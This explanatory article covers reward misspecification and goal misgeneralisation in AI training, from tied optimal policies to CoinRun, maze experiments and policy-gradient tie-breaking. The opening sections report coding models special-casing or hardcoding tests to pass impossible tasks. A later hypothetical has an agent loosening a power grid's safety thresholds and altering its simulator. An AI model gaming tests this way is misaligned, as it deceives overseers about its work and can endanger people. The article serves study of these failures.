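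A cheat passes and an honest program fails in every row of the table, yet GPT-5 cheated at rates from 1% to 92%, so GPT-5 was not simply maximising the test score. Zhong and colleagues tested models after their training had finished, so the rates reflect the models' existing habits and how they read the instructions. We can't tell from the rates whether those habits came from training tasks with no honest solution or from tasks where honest and cheating solutions tied for the highest reward. If a developer trained a model on these tasks and rewarded only passing, the reward would favour cheating equally under the strict and loose prompts.

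Newer models vary widely in how often they cheat. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) used 20 small tasks built on the same principle, each with four sound tests and one that contradicted the specification. Over 120 runs per model, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86%, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. In a later, exploratory run, Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time and Kimi K3 in 69% of runs, though Kimi usually explained the conflict to the user. These rates aren't comparable with those of *ImpossibleBench*, because the tasks and prompts differ. Claude helped with the study's code, and the researchers released the code and transcripts so that others could check the results.

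The original instructions were to follow the specification, but they also stated that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. When Ozer and Nti added that the specification takes priority and that a model may leave the bad test failing, the models did not cheat in any of the 280 runs. Some of the earlier cheating may therefore have resulted from unclear priorities in the instructions. But in about a third of the cheating runs, the model's reasoning described its approach as a hack, hardcoding or cheating.

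In Anthropic's own tests, another Claude model, Claude Mythos Preview, hacked 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and 20% when the prompt discouraged hacking, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of the company's assessment.

Two studies found opposite relationships between problem difficulty and cheating, but their tasks differed in whether an honest solution existed. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that coding agents seldom looked for a leaked answer on easy problems and did so more often on hard ones. These problems had honest solutions, so an agent had less reason to look for an alternative when the problem was easy. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the altered versions of easy problems than of hard ones. Honest work fails on these altered problems at every level of difficulty, and a successful cheat on a hard one may still require the agent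 to understand a lot of code.

Developers can remove such tasks from training or change what they reward. Anthropic has renewed its efforts to fix and remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour, and says that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. Developers could also reward a model for correctly reporting a faulty test. A reward of 1 would make the report tie with special-casing, and a higher reward would make it the better choice. Developers would then need a reliable way to tell correct reports from excuses.

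### Requiring every optimum to be good

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger defined an objective as outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it, given perfect training and unlimited data, are aligned with what people want. A weaker requirement is that at least one optimal policy be good, even if others are not. A pass-or-fail reward on solvable coding tasks meets the weaker requirement but not Hubinger's.

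If a reward satisfies the stricter definition, its designers don't need to know anything about the selection rule, but with real training data almost no reward can satisfy it. If deployment includes even one situation that training never reaches and where a bad action would do serious harm, some of the tied policies will take that action, whatever reward the designers choose.

Whether Hubinger's condition of unlimited data removes this problem depends on where the data come from. If every maze had the cheese in the corner, the corner policy would remain optimal however many mazes there were, and the reward for reaching the cheese would fail the definition. If the data included every kind of maze the mouse will ever meet, the corner policy would no longer be optimal, and the same reward would pass. No finite training run gets such data, so designers who have a good reward still depend on selection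 among the tied policies.

### Rewards that never reverse a preference

Skalse and colleagues compare the training reward with the intended reward across all policies, including those far from the maximum. They call the two rewards hackable if some policy has a higher V but a lower U than another, and unhackable otherwise. Two policies can therefore tie under an unhackable training reward even when the designers prefer one of them.

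A simplification is a stricter kind of unhackable reward that can only merge distinctions. It satisfies three conditions:

- If U(π) < U(π′), then V(π) ≤ V(π′).
- If U(π) = U(π′), then V(π) = V(π′).
- At least one pair of policies ties under V but not under U.

A simplification therefore keeps every truly optimal policy in the optimal set Π*. Let π* have the highest intended return, and let π be any other policy. If U(π) < U(π*), the first condition gives V(π) ≤ V(π*). If U(π) = U(π*), the second gives V(π) = V(π*). No policy scores higher than π* in training, so π* belongs to Π*. The loss due to the reward is zero, and any harm at the optimum comes from the selection among tied policies. An unhackable reward that is not a simplification guarantees only that at least one truly optimal policy remains in Π*. It may exclude others, because it may rank policies differently when they tie under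 the intended reward.

Suppose the owner now values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2, the training reward is 1 for each room, and the battery lasts for at most two rooms. Any two rooms are worth more to the owner than any one room, so the training reward never reverses a preference. It is a simplification, and all three ways of cleaning two rooms are optimal under it. The best for the owner is bedroom and kitchen, worth 3.5, and the worst is attic and bedroom, worth 2.5, so the choice among ties can reduce the value the owner gets by up to 1. If the kitchen were worth 3, the owner would prefer cleaning it alone to cleaning the other two rooms. The training reward would rank those policies the other way round, so the rewards would be hackable.

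The derivation evaluates both rewards in the same environment, so it gives no protection in a maze that training left out.

These guarantees also depend on the set of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is an unhackable reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to the intended one. They also prove that no such reward exists for the set of all policies that can act at random. If two rewards never rank any two policies in that set in opposite orders, they must rank all of them identically, unless one of the rewards gives every policy the same return.

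The robot shows why random behaviour makes such a difference. A robot that cleans the bedroom and kitchen 99% of the time and does nothing 1% of the time averages 1.98 in training and 3.465 under the intended reward. One that always cleans the attic and bedroom gets 2 and 2.5, so it scores higher in training even though the owner prefers the first robot. Whenever two policies tie under the training reward but differ in value to the owner, making the better one slightly unreliable creates a reversal like this. Reducing the chance of doing nothing brings the first robot's training score as close to the maximum as one likes. This fits another of their results, that the theorem still holds when only policies within some margin of the optimum are considered, however small that margin is, provided it is above zero.

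Despite the reversal, always cleaning the bedroom and kitchen remains optimal, so the optimal set still includes a good policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, partly because it counts excellent behaviours whose low training reward makes training unlikely to find them. They write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", but they also conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They advise using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and validating it before deployment.

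### When omitted goods compete with rewarded ones

Leaving something out of the reward creates a tie only if a policy can provide it without losing any reward. A robot rewarded for cleaning the attic and bedroom earns the same reward if it also cleans the kitchen. But if its battery lasts for only two rooms, cleaning the kitchen means skipping a rewarded room, so the only optimal policy leaves the kitchen dirty.

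Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell generalised this in a 2020 model, which the philosopher Neth restates and criticises in *Against Proxy Optimization*. In the model, the world has several measurable features, each with a lowest possible value. Intended utility depends on all of them, but the training objective depends on only some. More of any feature is always better, but uses up more of a limited budget. Any state that maximises the training objective therefore has every omitted feature at its lowest value. If an omitted feature were higher, lowering it would free resources to raise one that the objective includes, so the objective would not be at its maximum. Several states can tie for the maximum, but all of them have the omitted features at their lowest values, so no rule for choosing among them can restore those features.

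In Neth's example, x and y are amounts of happiness and beauty, neither can be negative, and the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Intended utility is x + y, but the objective is x alone. Intended utility is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. An optimiser that starts from x = y = 3, where some of the budget is unused, can first raise x to about 3.58 without lowering y, which raises the total from 6 to 6.58. After that, it can raise x only by lowering y. The total is back to 6 at x = 4 and y = 2, and at the maximum of the objective, x is about 4.25 and y is 0.

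Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell added a mathematical condition under which maximising the objective eventually makes things arbitrarily bad. Neth objects that the harm follows only if the omitted features can fall far enough. For example, starting from x = y = 2, the optimiser ends at 4.25, which is better than the original 4. Neth also objects that the condition rules out any intended utility with a lower limit, although the same kind of failure can occur with such a utility.

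Neth proposes two replacement assumptions, each of which makes every optimum bad by a different standard. The first is that every truly best state keeps some omitted feature above its minimum, which implies that no optimum of the training objective is truly best. The second, which is stronger, is that some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the objective then ends in a state worse than the starting point. Whether the second assumption is reasonable depends on the case. In the example, it holds when x and y start at 3 and fails when they start at 2. The results also cover only the end of the process, not how soon the harm begins.

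Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest repeatedly changing which features the objective counts, so that it always includes the ones that matter most and least at the margin. Under their assumptions, this method reaches the best state. Neth replies that designers who could measure every feature and its importance would have little need for an incomplete objective.

Marklund and colleagues argue that a highly capable agent will tend to cause catastrophe under almost any fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. They don't assume that goods compete for a budget. In one example, a coding agent runs an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Designers can patch each exploit they know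 of, but Marklund and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every exploit in advance.

The main theorem of Marklund and colleagues is that a safe reward must contain at least D/p bits of information about the designers' preferences. Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a fully informed agent could bring about any one outcome. D is a KL divergence that grows as the designers' safety threshold rises above what an agent would achieve by maximising an arbitrary reward. If the threshold is 0.5, such an agent would achieve 0.001 and p is one in a million, then D is about 4 and the minimum is about four million bits. That is half a megabyte, which designers could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues get impractically large numbers because they assume that safe outcomes are far rarer than in this example, so that specifying a single one might take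 terabytes.

The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. In a second version, outcomes within a group can share the same value, but knowing one group's value still doesn't help predict another's. Human preferences are probably more regular than that, so less information would be needed. Marklund and colleagues still expect the requirement to be prohibitive, because similar outcomes tend to be out of reach together, so a safe plan would still need a great many alternatives.

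Some of the catastrophe in this model comes from how the agent chooses among tied policies. A reward of zero for every outcome contains no information, so by the theorem the agent falls below the safety threshold. Yet every policy is optimal under this reward, so the optimal set mixes harmless policies with harmful ones. The agent does badly because of the fixed numbering it uses to break ties. Marklund and colleagues also analyse an agent that incurs a KL penalty for departing from policies chosen without any knowledge of the environment, which they regard as useless but benign. Under the same zero reward, that agent keeps to the benign policies and stays above the threshold.

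## Experiments that leave ties in place or remove them

When the reward is correct, a mouse that runs to an empty corner does so because training chose the wrong one of several tied policies. Researchers can test this explanation by building training levels (a level is one layout of a game) in which two goals earn the same reward, training an agent on them, and then changing the levels so that the goals earn different rewards. If the tie caused the failure, adding such changed levels to training should prevent it, even if the reward function and the network stay the same.

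### The first demonstrations

Langosco and colleagues modified games from Procgen, a collection with randomly generated levels. Shah and colleagues built their own small grid worlds.

| Experiment | Goals that scored alike in training | Change at test | Behaviour at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reach the coin, or run to the right | Coin in a random place | Usually ran to the end and missed the coin |
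| Maze with fixed cheese | Reach the cheese, or reach the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a yellow line | Reach a line, or reach something yellow | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time (102 trials) |
| Keys and chests | Open chests, or collect keys | Twice as many keys as chests, instead of the reverse | Collected every key before opening the last chests |
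| Monster gridworld | Prefer shields while monsters remain, or prefer them always | Episodes of 200 steps instead of 25 | Kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone |

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level full of monsters and obstacles and earns 10 points for touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. In testing, some agents still touched the coin when it was elsewhere, but an agent can do that by accident on its way to the end. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and made the coin invisible, the agent's average reward hardly changed, so seeing the coin had little effect on its route.

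The failure mostly disappeared once training separated the goals. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels. In the version by Shah and colleagues, agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere at test.

In the original CoinRun levels, the coin lay next to a wall, so running to the right and running to the wall also earned the same reward. Langosco and colleagues separated these two goals by letting the agent pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going through it every time. The training algorithm also uses a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest just before the wall and did not differ significantly depending on whether a coin was visible. The policy and the critic, though trained together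 on the same rewards, had therefore learned different unintended goals, with the policy moving right and the critic valuing the wall.

In the maze with the yellow line, the line appeared in random places, so the agent could not rely on position. The line's shape and colour always went together in training, and when the test separated them, the agent usually followed colour. The training reward fits either goal, so this counts as a failure only if someone has decided that the agent should seek lines.

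### Ties that were only approximate

In keys and chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. When chests are plentiful, looking for keys is nearly always worthwhile. Always looking for keys is not quite the best policy, though, because a detour for an extra key delays the next chest and lowers the discounted return. During testing, half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key symbols in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying.

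The monster gridworld begins with five monsters, five shields and five apples. Collecting an apple gives a reward of 1, and colliding with a monster gives −1 unless the agent has a shield, in which case both the shield and the monster disappear. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples afterwards. In a 25-step episode, some monsters are almost always left, so an agent that always prefers shields does well.

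The training data contained information that distinguished the two goals. The agents ate some apples and earned rewards for them, while no shield ever earned a reward by itself, so always preferring shields was only near-optimal. When tested on long episodes, agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes, but they still collected some apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had encountered situations without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

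Shah and colleagues also describe a case that nobody set up on purpose. An agent learned to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order alongside a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced that partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and scored far worse than random movement would have, although it could observe its own penalties. Most of the other demonstrations come from levels designed to produce the failure, so they are poor evidence of how common it is.

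### How rare distinguishing levels can be

Abdel Sadek and colleagues study how many distinguishing levels training must include before policies that pursue an unintended goal stop scoring well. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the unintended goal also earns the best intended return. A level is distinguishing by a margin C if at least one such policy falls more than C short of that return. Moving the cheese out of the corner usually makes a maze distinguishing, but if walls block the mouse from reaching the cheese, every policy earns zero and the maze is non-distinguishing.

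Suppose that a share α of training levels are distinguishing, the rest are non-distinguishing, and returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is no larger than ε, the near-optimal set Π_ε contains a policy that pursues the unintended goal in every level. This policy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α, which is within the margin ε.

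The loss can be much larger after training. If a share β of the levels in use are distinguishing, the same policy loses more than βC. With α = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, it loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.45 in use.

In the ten-move maze, the corner policy loses 0.387 whenever the cheese is not in the corner. If that happens in 2% of the training mazes, the average loss is about 0.008. Pausing for one step before going to the cheese loses 0.039 in every maze. The corner policy, which ignores the cheese, therefore scores higher than a policy that fetches the cheese one step late, until the cheese is outside the corner in 10% of the training mazes.

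If training found the exact maximum (ε = 0), any positive share of such mazes would remove the corner policy from the optimal set. The theorem therefore covers both an exact tie, when α is zero, and a near-tie that imperfect training fails to break.

### Judging a policy by its worst level

A large loss in a rare level may barely change a policy's average return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore consider an objective based on regret, which is the best return available in a level minus the return the policy gets there. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret is smallest. In practice, a procedure called the adversary picks levels where the current policy has high regret, the policy trains on them, and the cycle repeats.

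The second theorem states that any policy within ε of the minimum for this objective falls at most ε short of the best return on any mixture of levels it meets later. Because the policy can observe the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the minimum is a largest regret of zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore in any mixture of them. Conversely, any policy that stays within ε of the best return for every possible mixture is within ε of the minimum.

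The mouse's corner policy has a regret of 0.387 in a maze where the cheese has been moved, however rare that maze is. The policy that pauses has a regret of 0.039 in every maze. Under minimax regret, only the pausing policy is within a margin of 0.05. Under average return, if 2% of mazes are distinguishing and the margin is 0.01, only the corner policy is within the margin.

An adversary that picks the levels where the policy's return is lowest tends to pick mazes where nobody can reach the cheese, and the mouse learns nothing from those. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in the corner maze, for most training mixtures around 80% of the mazes the adversary stored were unsolvable, and the policies failed even in ordinary mazes. An unsolvable maze has zero regret, so an adversary that selects for high regret and measures it correctly would not favor it.

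The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The designers can train on distinguishing levels, although they need not know in advance which levels those are or what the unintended goal is.
- The reward is correct in those levels.
- The adversary finds the levels with the highest regret. If it misses the highest regret by up to η, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η.
- The policy can observe everything relevant about the level.

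If the cheese could be behind either of two closed doors, no policy would have zero regret in both cases. Training would then not reward reducing regret in other levels below the amount that is unavoidable in this one. The guarantee for those levels would weaken by the difference between that amount and the lowest regret achievable in them.

### What happened in training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried ordinary and regret-based training in three grid games. The cheese was usually in the top-left corner in the first game and on a dish in the second. The third was a version of keys and chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the distinguishing ones. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

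Under ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed mixture, policies misgeneralised in the corner maze and in keys and chests until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The failing policies still scored well on ordinary levels and were good at reaching the corner or the dish, so they had learned to play the game.

These thresholds differ from the 2% that sufficed in CoinRun, and there is probably no general threshold. They also depend on inductive bias. The agent's input showed the dish in six layers and the cheese in one. When each had a single layer, ordinary training became more robust at low shares, although the rewards were the same.

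Longer training helped a little. With 0.1% distinguishing levels in the dish game, ordinary training gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps. This fits the first theorem if longer training means a smaller ε. With lower shares of distinguishing levels, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

The regret-based methods store levels with high estimated regret and train on them. One, prioritised level replay, can only reuse levels that the original mixture has produced. Another, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels, so it can turn one useful level into many similar ones. In the corner maze, every regret-based version generalised correctly when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some did so with a smaller share.

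ACCEL with an exact measure of regret gave the best results. It was robust in all three games at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. But the exact measure relied on an algorithm that computed the best possible return for each level, which designers can't do for most tasks. The realistic alternative was to estimate regret as the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a level minus its recent average there.

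That estimate failed in keys and chests. An agent that has never played a distinguishing level well has a low personal best there, so its estimated regret is small even when its true regret is large. The adversary then neglects the levels that matter most. ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in this game, apparently because its ability to edit levels amplified the effect of the biased estimates.

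If no training level is distinguishing, replay cannot find one. ACCEL still prevented misgeneralisation from that starting point when the researchers allowed edits that could move the cheese. So the original mixture of levels matters less than whether the search can reach distinguishing ones. When the researchers tried 122 cheese positions in a single maze, even some successfully trained policies did poorly at certain positions. The regret-based runs in the two cheese games also took about 80 minutes instead of 40.

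### Keeping several goals open

Minimax regret needs a reward in the distinguishing levels. Another approach needs only examples of new situations, without rewards or correct answers. It learns several hypotheses that all fit the training data, then uses a small amount of extra information to choose between them.

Shah and colleagues give an example of why this might help. Alice twice books a non-stop night flight when every alternative has a stop. An assistant explains her choices by giving weights to cost, number of stops and flying at night. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, which fit both choices. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 also fit, but an assistant that used them would pick expensive night flights. If the assistant keeps both hypotheses, it can learn which is right by seeing Alice choose once between a cheap daytime non-stop flight and an expensive night-time one.

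Averaging the two hypotheses can be unsafe. The averaged weights are 0, −5 and −0.5, so price no longer counts. Doubling the second set of weights would not change the choices they produce on their own, but the average would then favour expensive night flights.

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) developed a method of this kind for classifying images and text. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier can then label the photographs correctly using either the animal or the background. The method trains one network with several outputs, called heads, each of which must label the training images correctly. It also penalises statistical dependence between the heads' predictions on unlabelled images from the new setting.

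Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because two heads could always give opposite answers while using the same feature. Training several networks separately is not enough either, since each may learn the same simple feature. After training, a person labels the images on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head with the most correct answers. In the example, labeling a single photograph of a cow in the desert could be enough to choose between the heads.

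In tasks where a misleading feature predicted every training label perfectly, Lee and colleagues' method did better with 4 labels from the new setting than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. But the unlabelled images must include the ambiguous cases. If they contain no cows on sand and no camels on grass, there are no images on which the heads would give different answers. One of the heads must also have learned the right hypothesis, or choosing the best head still gives a wrong classifier.

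In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to reinforcement learning. After training on the usual levels, their agent explored 50 levels that had the coin in random places and gave no reward. Their algorithm compared this experience with the training data and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A person looked at one typical image for each reward and picked the one for reaching the coin. The agent then trained on that reward for another 100,000 steps, and the researchers tested it on 50,000 new levels.

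| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random cycle of moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Average of both candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| Candidate reward chosen by a person | 71.70% |

Standard training beat running aimlessly to the right by less than four percentage points, and adding one bit of human information raised the margin to 16. Part of the gain may come from practice in the new kind of level, though that practice lasted only 100,000 steps, compared with 200 million in the original training. The agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The paper's full title announces a solution to goal misgeneralisation, but a test in one game isn't enough to support that claim. The algorithm is also proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check how it arrives at its candidates.

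A system could also keep all its hypotheses after training and ask a person whenever the hypotheses disagree. Shah and colleagues point out that requiring unanimity may make such a system too cautious to be useful. If it weighs the hypotheses by their probability instead, its behaviour depends heavily on the probabilities it started with.

### When no distinguishing case is available

A better reward can't make up for cases missing from training. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, asked the language model GPT-4 what might go wrong with a mouse trained to find cheese near the upper right corner. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the cheese and its location were impossible to tell apart. The researchers let the mouse run in mazes with the cheese anywhere, had GPT-4 compare pairs of runs, and trained a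 reward model on its preferences. They then continued training the mouse in the original mazes with the new reward.

This improved generalisation at seven of the sizes they tried for the region containing the cheese. It made no difference when the cheese was always in the same square, since no reward model can break a tie between policies that behave identically in training. GPT-4 correctly judged whether a run reached the cheese 77% of the time, on a test where guessing would have given 50%. It could solve only 10% of the mazes itself, so a model may be able to supervise a task that it can't do.

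Designers can easily move a piece of cheese, but many other features of the world stay fixed throughout training because designers don't think to vary them. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to schedule Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Booking restaurants would have earned the same approval as booking whatever Alice prefers, and only the pandemic would have distinguished the two policies. Other tests are hard to build even when designers think of them. In training, a system that behaves well only because it expects to be shut down otherwise acts exactly like a well-intentioned one. To distinguish them, designers would need a situation in which the system wrongly expects to get away with bad behaviour.

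Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that if no accessible level is distinguishing, designers may need other methods, such as having the agent recognise unfamiliar situations and ask an expert. This leaves the tie in place and is meant to limit the damage, but it depends on the agent noticing that something has changed.

Cases that distinguish between the policies can also do harm if their reward is wrong. Suppose a bug rewards the mouse for reaching the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. Under this reward, going to the cheese has high regret in those mazes. The adversary then supplies more of them, and training pushes the mouse towards the corner. These mazes would be rare in ordinary training, so the bug would have less effect there.

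It can be hard to tell whether a model misbehaves because its training left out certain cases or because its reward was wrong. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences and that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Its training may have included few harmful requests, so that always being informative earned the same reward as being informative only when it was harmless. But the labellers who compared its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so the reward may have favoured such advice. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the labellers had disagreed. Adding harmful requests to the training data would help if there had been too few, but if the reward favoured the bad advice, it would reinforce that advice unless the labelling instructions changed too.

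## What the training algorithm selects among equal rewards

Training ends with a single policy even when the tied policies earn the same reward on every training case. The way the algorithm updates the policy can then determine which one it ends with. For example, suppose a language model has three possible answers to a question. A and B are correct and earn 1, while C is wrong and earns 0. Before training, the model gives A with probability 0.3, B with 0.1 and C with 0.6.

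Every policy that never gives C is optimal, including "always A", "always B" and every mixture of the two. The table shows where four methods end up after enough training with exact averages instead of random samples.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty for leaving the starting policy, reduced towards zero | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Entropy bonus, reduced towards zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
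| Natural policy gradient, no penalty | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Plain policy gradient, no penalty | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All four earn the maximum reward, but the difference can matter a lot. If one of A and B solves a coding problem honestly and the other special-cases the tests, the plain policy gradient eliminates B, even if B is the honest solution.

### Penalties and bonuses

The e^(r/τ) formula for the KL penalty preserves the starting ratio between tied answers, so A stays three times as likely as B at every penalty weight τ. C's share falls from 36% when τ is 1 to 0.007% when τ is 0.1. As τ approaches zero, the policy approaches 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B.

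Of the optimal policies, this mixture also has the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy, at about 0.92. The divergence is about 1.06 for an even split, 1.20 for always giving A and 2.30 for always giving B.

An entropy bonus amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. The best policy under the bonus gives A and B the same probability, regardless of the original 3:1 ratio. But the pull towards an even split weakens as the bonus shrinks, so a run that cuts the bonus quickly may not reach that policy and may keep some of the original imbalance.

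Breaking a tie this way can be done with very little loss of reward. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves that the loss caused by the penalty shrinks exponentially as 1/τ grows. An older bound limits the loss only to τ times the KL divergence between the closest optimal policy and the starting one. For the three answers with τ at 0.1, the older bound is 0.092, while the actual loss is about 0.00007.

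### Measuring a step by its effect on the policy

Policy-gradient methods repeatedly adjust the model's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. That direction depends on how the method measures the size of a step. In the simplest case, each answer has one parameter, called a logit, and the answer's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit. The plain policy gradient measures a step by the change in the logits, while the natural policy gradient measures it by the change in the policy, using the KL divergence between the old and new policies.

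Under the natural policy gradient with very small steps, each answer's log-probability changes at a rate equal to its reward minus the current average reward:

d/dt log p(answer) = r(answer) − average reward

A and B have the same reward, so their log-probabilities rise at the same rate and the 3:1 ratio of their probabilities never changes. After time t (the number of updates multiplied by the step size), each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(rt). This is the formula for the KL penalty with t in place of 1/τ, so an unpenalised run at time 10 has exactly the policy that is best under a penalty of weight 0.1.

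Müller and Cayci prove that the same correspondence holds for discounted problems with many steps and finitely many states and actions. The natural policy gradient therefore converges to the optimal policy closest to the starting one, even without a penalty in the objective. Their result covers the continuous-time version of the method with a separate parameter for every state and action, whereas a neural network shares parameters across many states.

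A related method penalises each update for moving away from the current policy rather than the original one. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method also becomes the natural policy gradient when the steps are small. The policy can then move as far from the original model as the reward requires, while tied answers keep their original ratio of probabilities.

### Why equally good actions can get unequal shares

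In problems with many steps, the best penalised policy also approaches a single optimal policy as the penalty's weight shrinks to zero. Jhaveri and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, this is the optimal policy with the smallest penalty. The theorem requires at least one optimal policy to have a finite penalty, so the reference policy must sometimes take that policy's actions. The selected policy's choices in states it never visits add nothing to the penalty.

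Even when the reference policy is uniform, the selected policy does not always choose evenly among the optimal actions in each state. For example, suppose the first move takes the system to one of two rooms, where it stays permanently, and both first moves are optimal. In the left room both available actions are optimal at every step, but in the right room only one of the two is.

A uniform policy in the left room has no penalty. In the right room, an optimal policy must always take the one good action, which adds a penalty of log 2 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, those later penalties add up to nine times log 2. The optimal policy with the smallest penalty therefore chooses the left room 2⁹ = 512 times as often as the right, although both rooms bring the same reward.

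The natural policy gradient ends with the same odds. While the policy is still learning which action works in the right room, going right earns a little less than going left. This disadvantage later disappears, but by then the updates have created a lasting preference for going left, with a difference of exactly nine times log 2 between the two first moves.

Jhaveri and colleagues found the same effect in an example with three states and two actions. Under the usual vanishing penalty, in one state their learned policies put all the probability on a single action, even though both actions were optimal. They propose a remedy called temperature decoupling ("temperature" is the penalty weight). It calculates each action's value with a weight σ, then chooses actions using a larger weight τ. As both shrink, σ must become negligible compared with τ.

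In the two rooms, decoupling changes the odds from 2⁹ to 2^(9σ/τ). If σ is τ², the odds are about 1.9 to 1 when τ is 0.1 and 1.06 to 1 when τ is 0.01. As τ approaches 0, the policy becomes the reference policy with the suboptimal actions removed in each state and the remaining probabilities rescaled. The proof requires the reference policy to give the best actions at least some fixed share of probability in every state. At any given τ, the decoupled policy doesn't maximise the penalised objective, so designers give up some of that objective to control which optimum they approach.

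For the three answers, decoupling makes no difference. There are no later steps, so both methods end at 0.75 and 0.25.

### Why the plain gradient favours the likelier answer

In the plain policy gradient, each logit changes at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The probability enters because the model learns about an answer only by giving it, and it gives likelier answers more often. The average reward is 1 − p(C), so A and B both exceed it by p(C). Subtracting the rate for B from the rate for A gives

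d/dt log(p(A)/p(B)) = (p(A) − p(B)) × p(C)

At the start, this is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. A is ahead, so its lead grows, which increases the first factor, while the second factor shrinks as C becomes less likely. The table compares the two kinds of gradient at points where both give the same probability of a wrong answer.

| Probability of C | Natural gradient: time | Natural gradient: A to B | Plain gradient: time | Plain gradient: A to B |
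|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 3 to 1 | 0 | 3 to 1 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 3 to 1 | 9 | 8 to 1 |
| 1% | 5.0 | 3 to 1 | 59 | 24 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 7.3 | 3 to 1 | 520 | 74 to 1 |
| 0.01% | 9.6 | 3 to 1 | 5,050 | 232 to 1 |

The drift toward A continues even after C has almost gone. Late in training, p(C) is close to 1/(2t), so the logarithm of the ratio of p(A) to p(B) grows at a rate of about 1/(2t). Over time, that rate adds up to half the logarithm of t, which has no upper limit, so the ratio itself grows roughly as the square root of t. p(A) therefore approaches 1, but slowly. If training stops when 99% of answers are correct, the policy still gives B about 4% of the time.

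Rad and colleagues analyse the same competition for any number of right and wrong answers under GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). This widely used algorithm samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. The division changes how fast the policy moves but not the path it takes, so for the three answers, the ratio of A to B at each level of C is the same as it would be without the division. With a perfect checker, the ratio grows in proportion to t instead of the square root of t.

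Training favors the correct answer that starts with the highest probability. If two correct answers share the highest probability exactly, they remain tied. The probabilities of wrong answers become more equal as they all shrink. Rad and colleagues also show that an unreliable checker doesn't change which correct answer is favored if it passes correct answers more often than wrong ones and has one error rate for all correct answers and one for all wrong answers. Their experiments trained a small language model to write Python programs and tested what happens when the checker becomes worse than chance, so the results support their account of noisy rewards more than their account of competition between correct answers.

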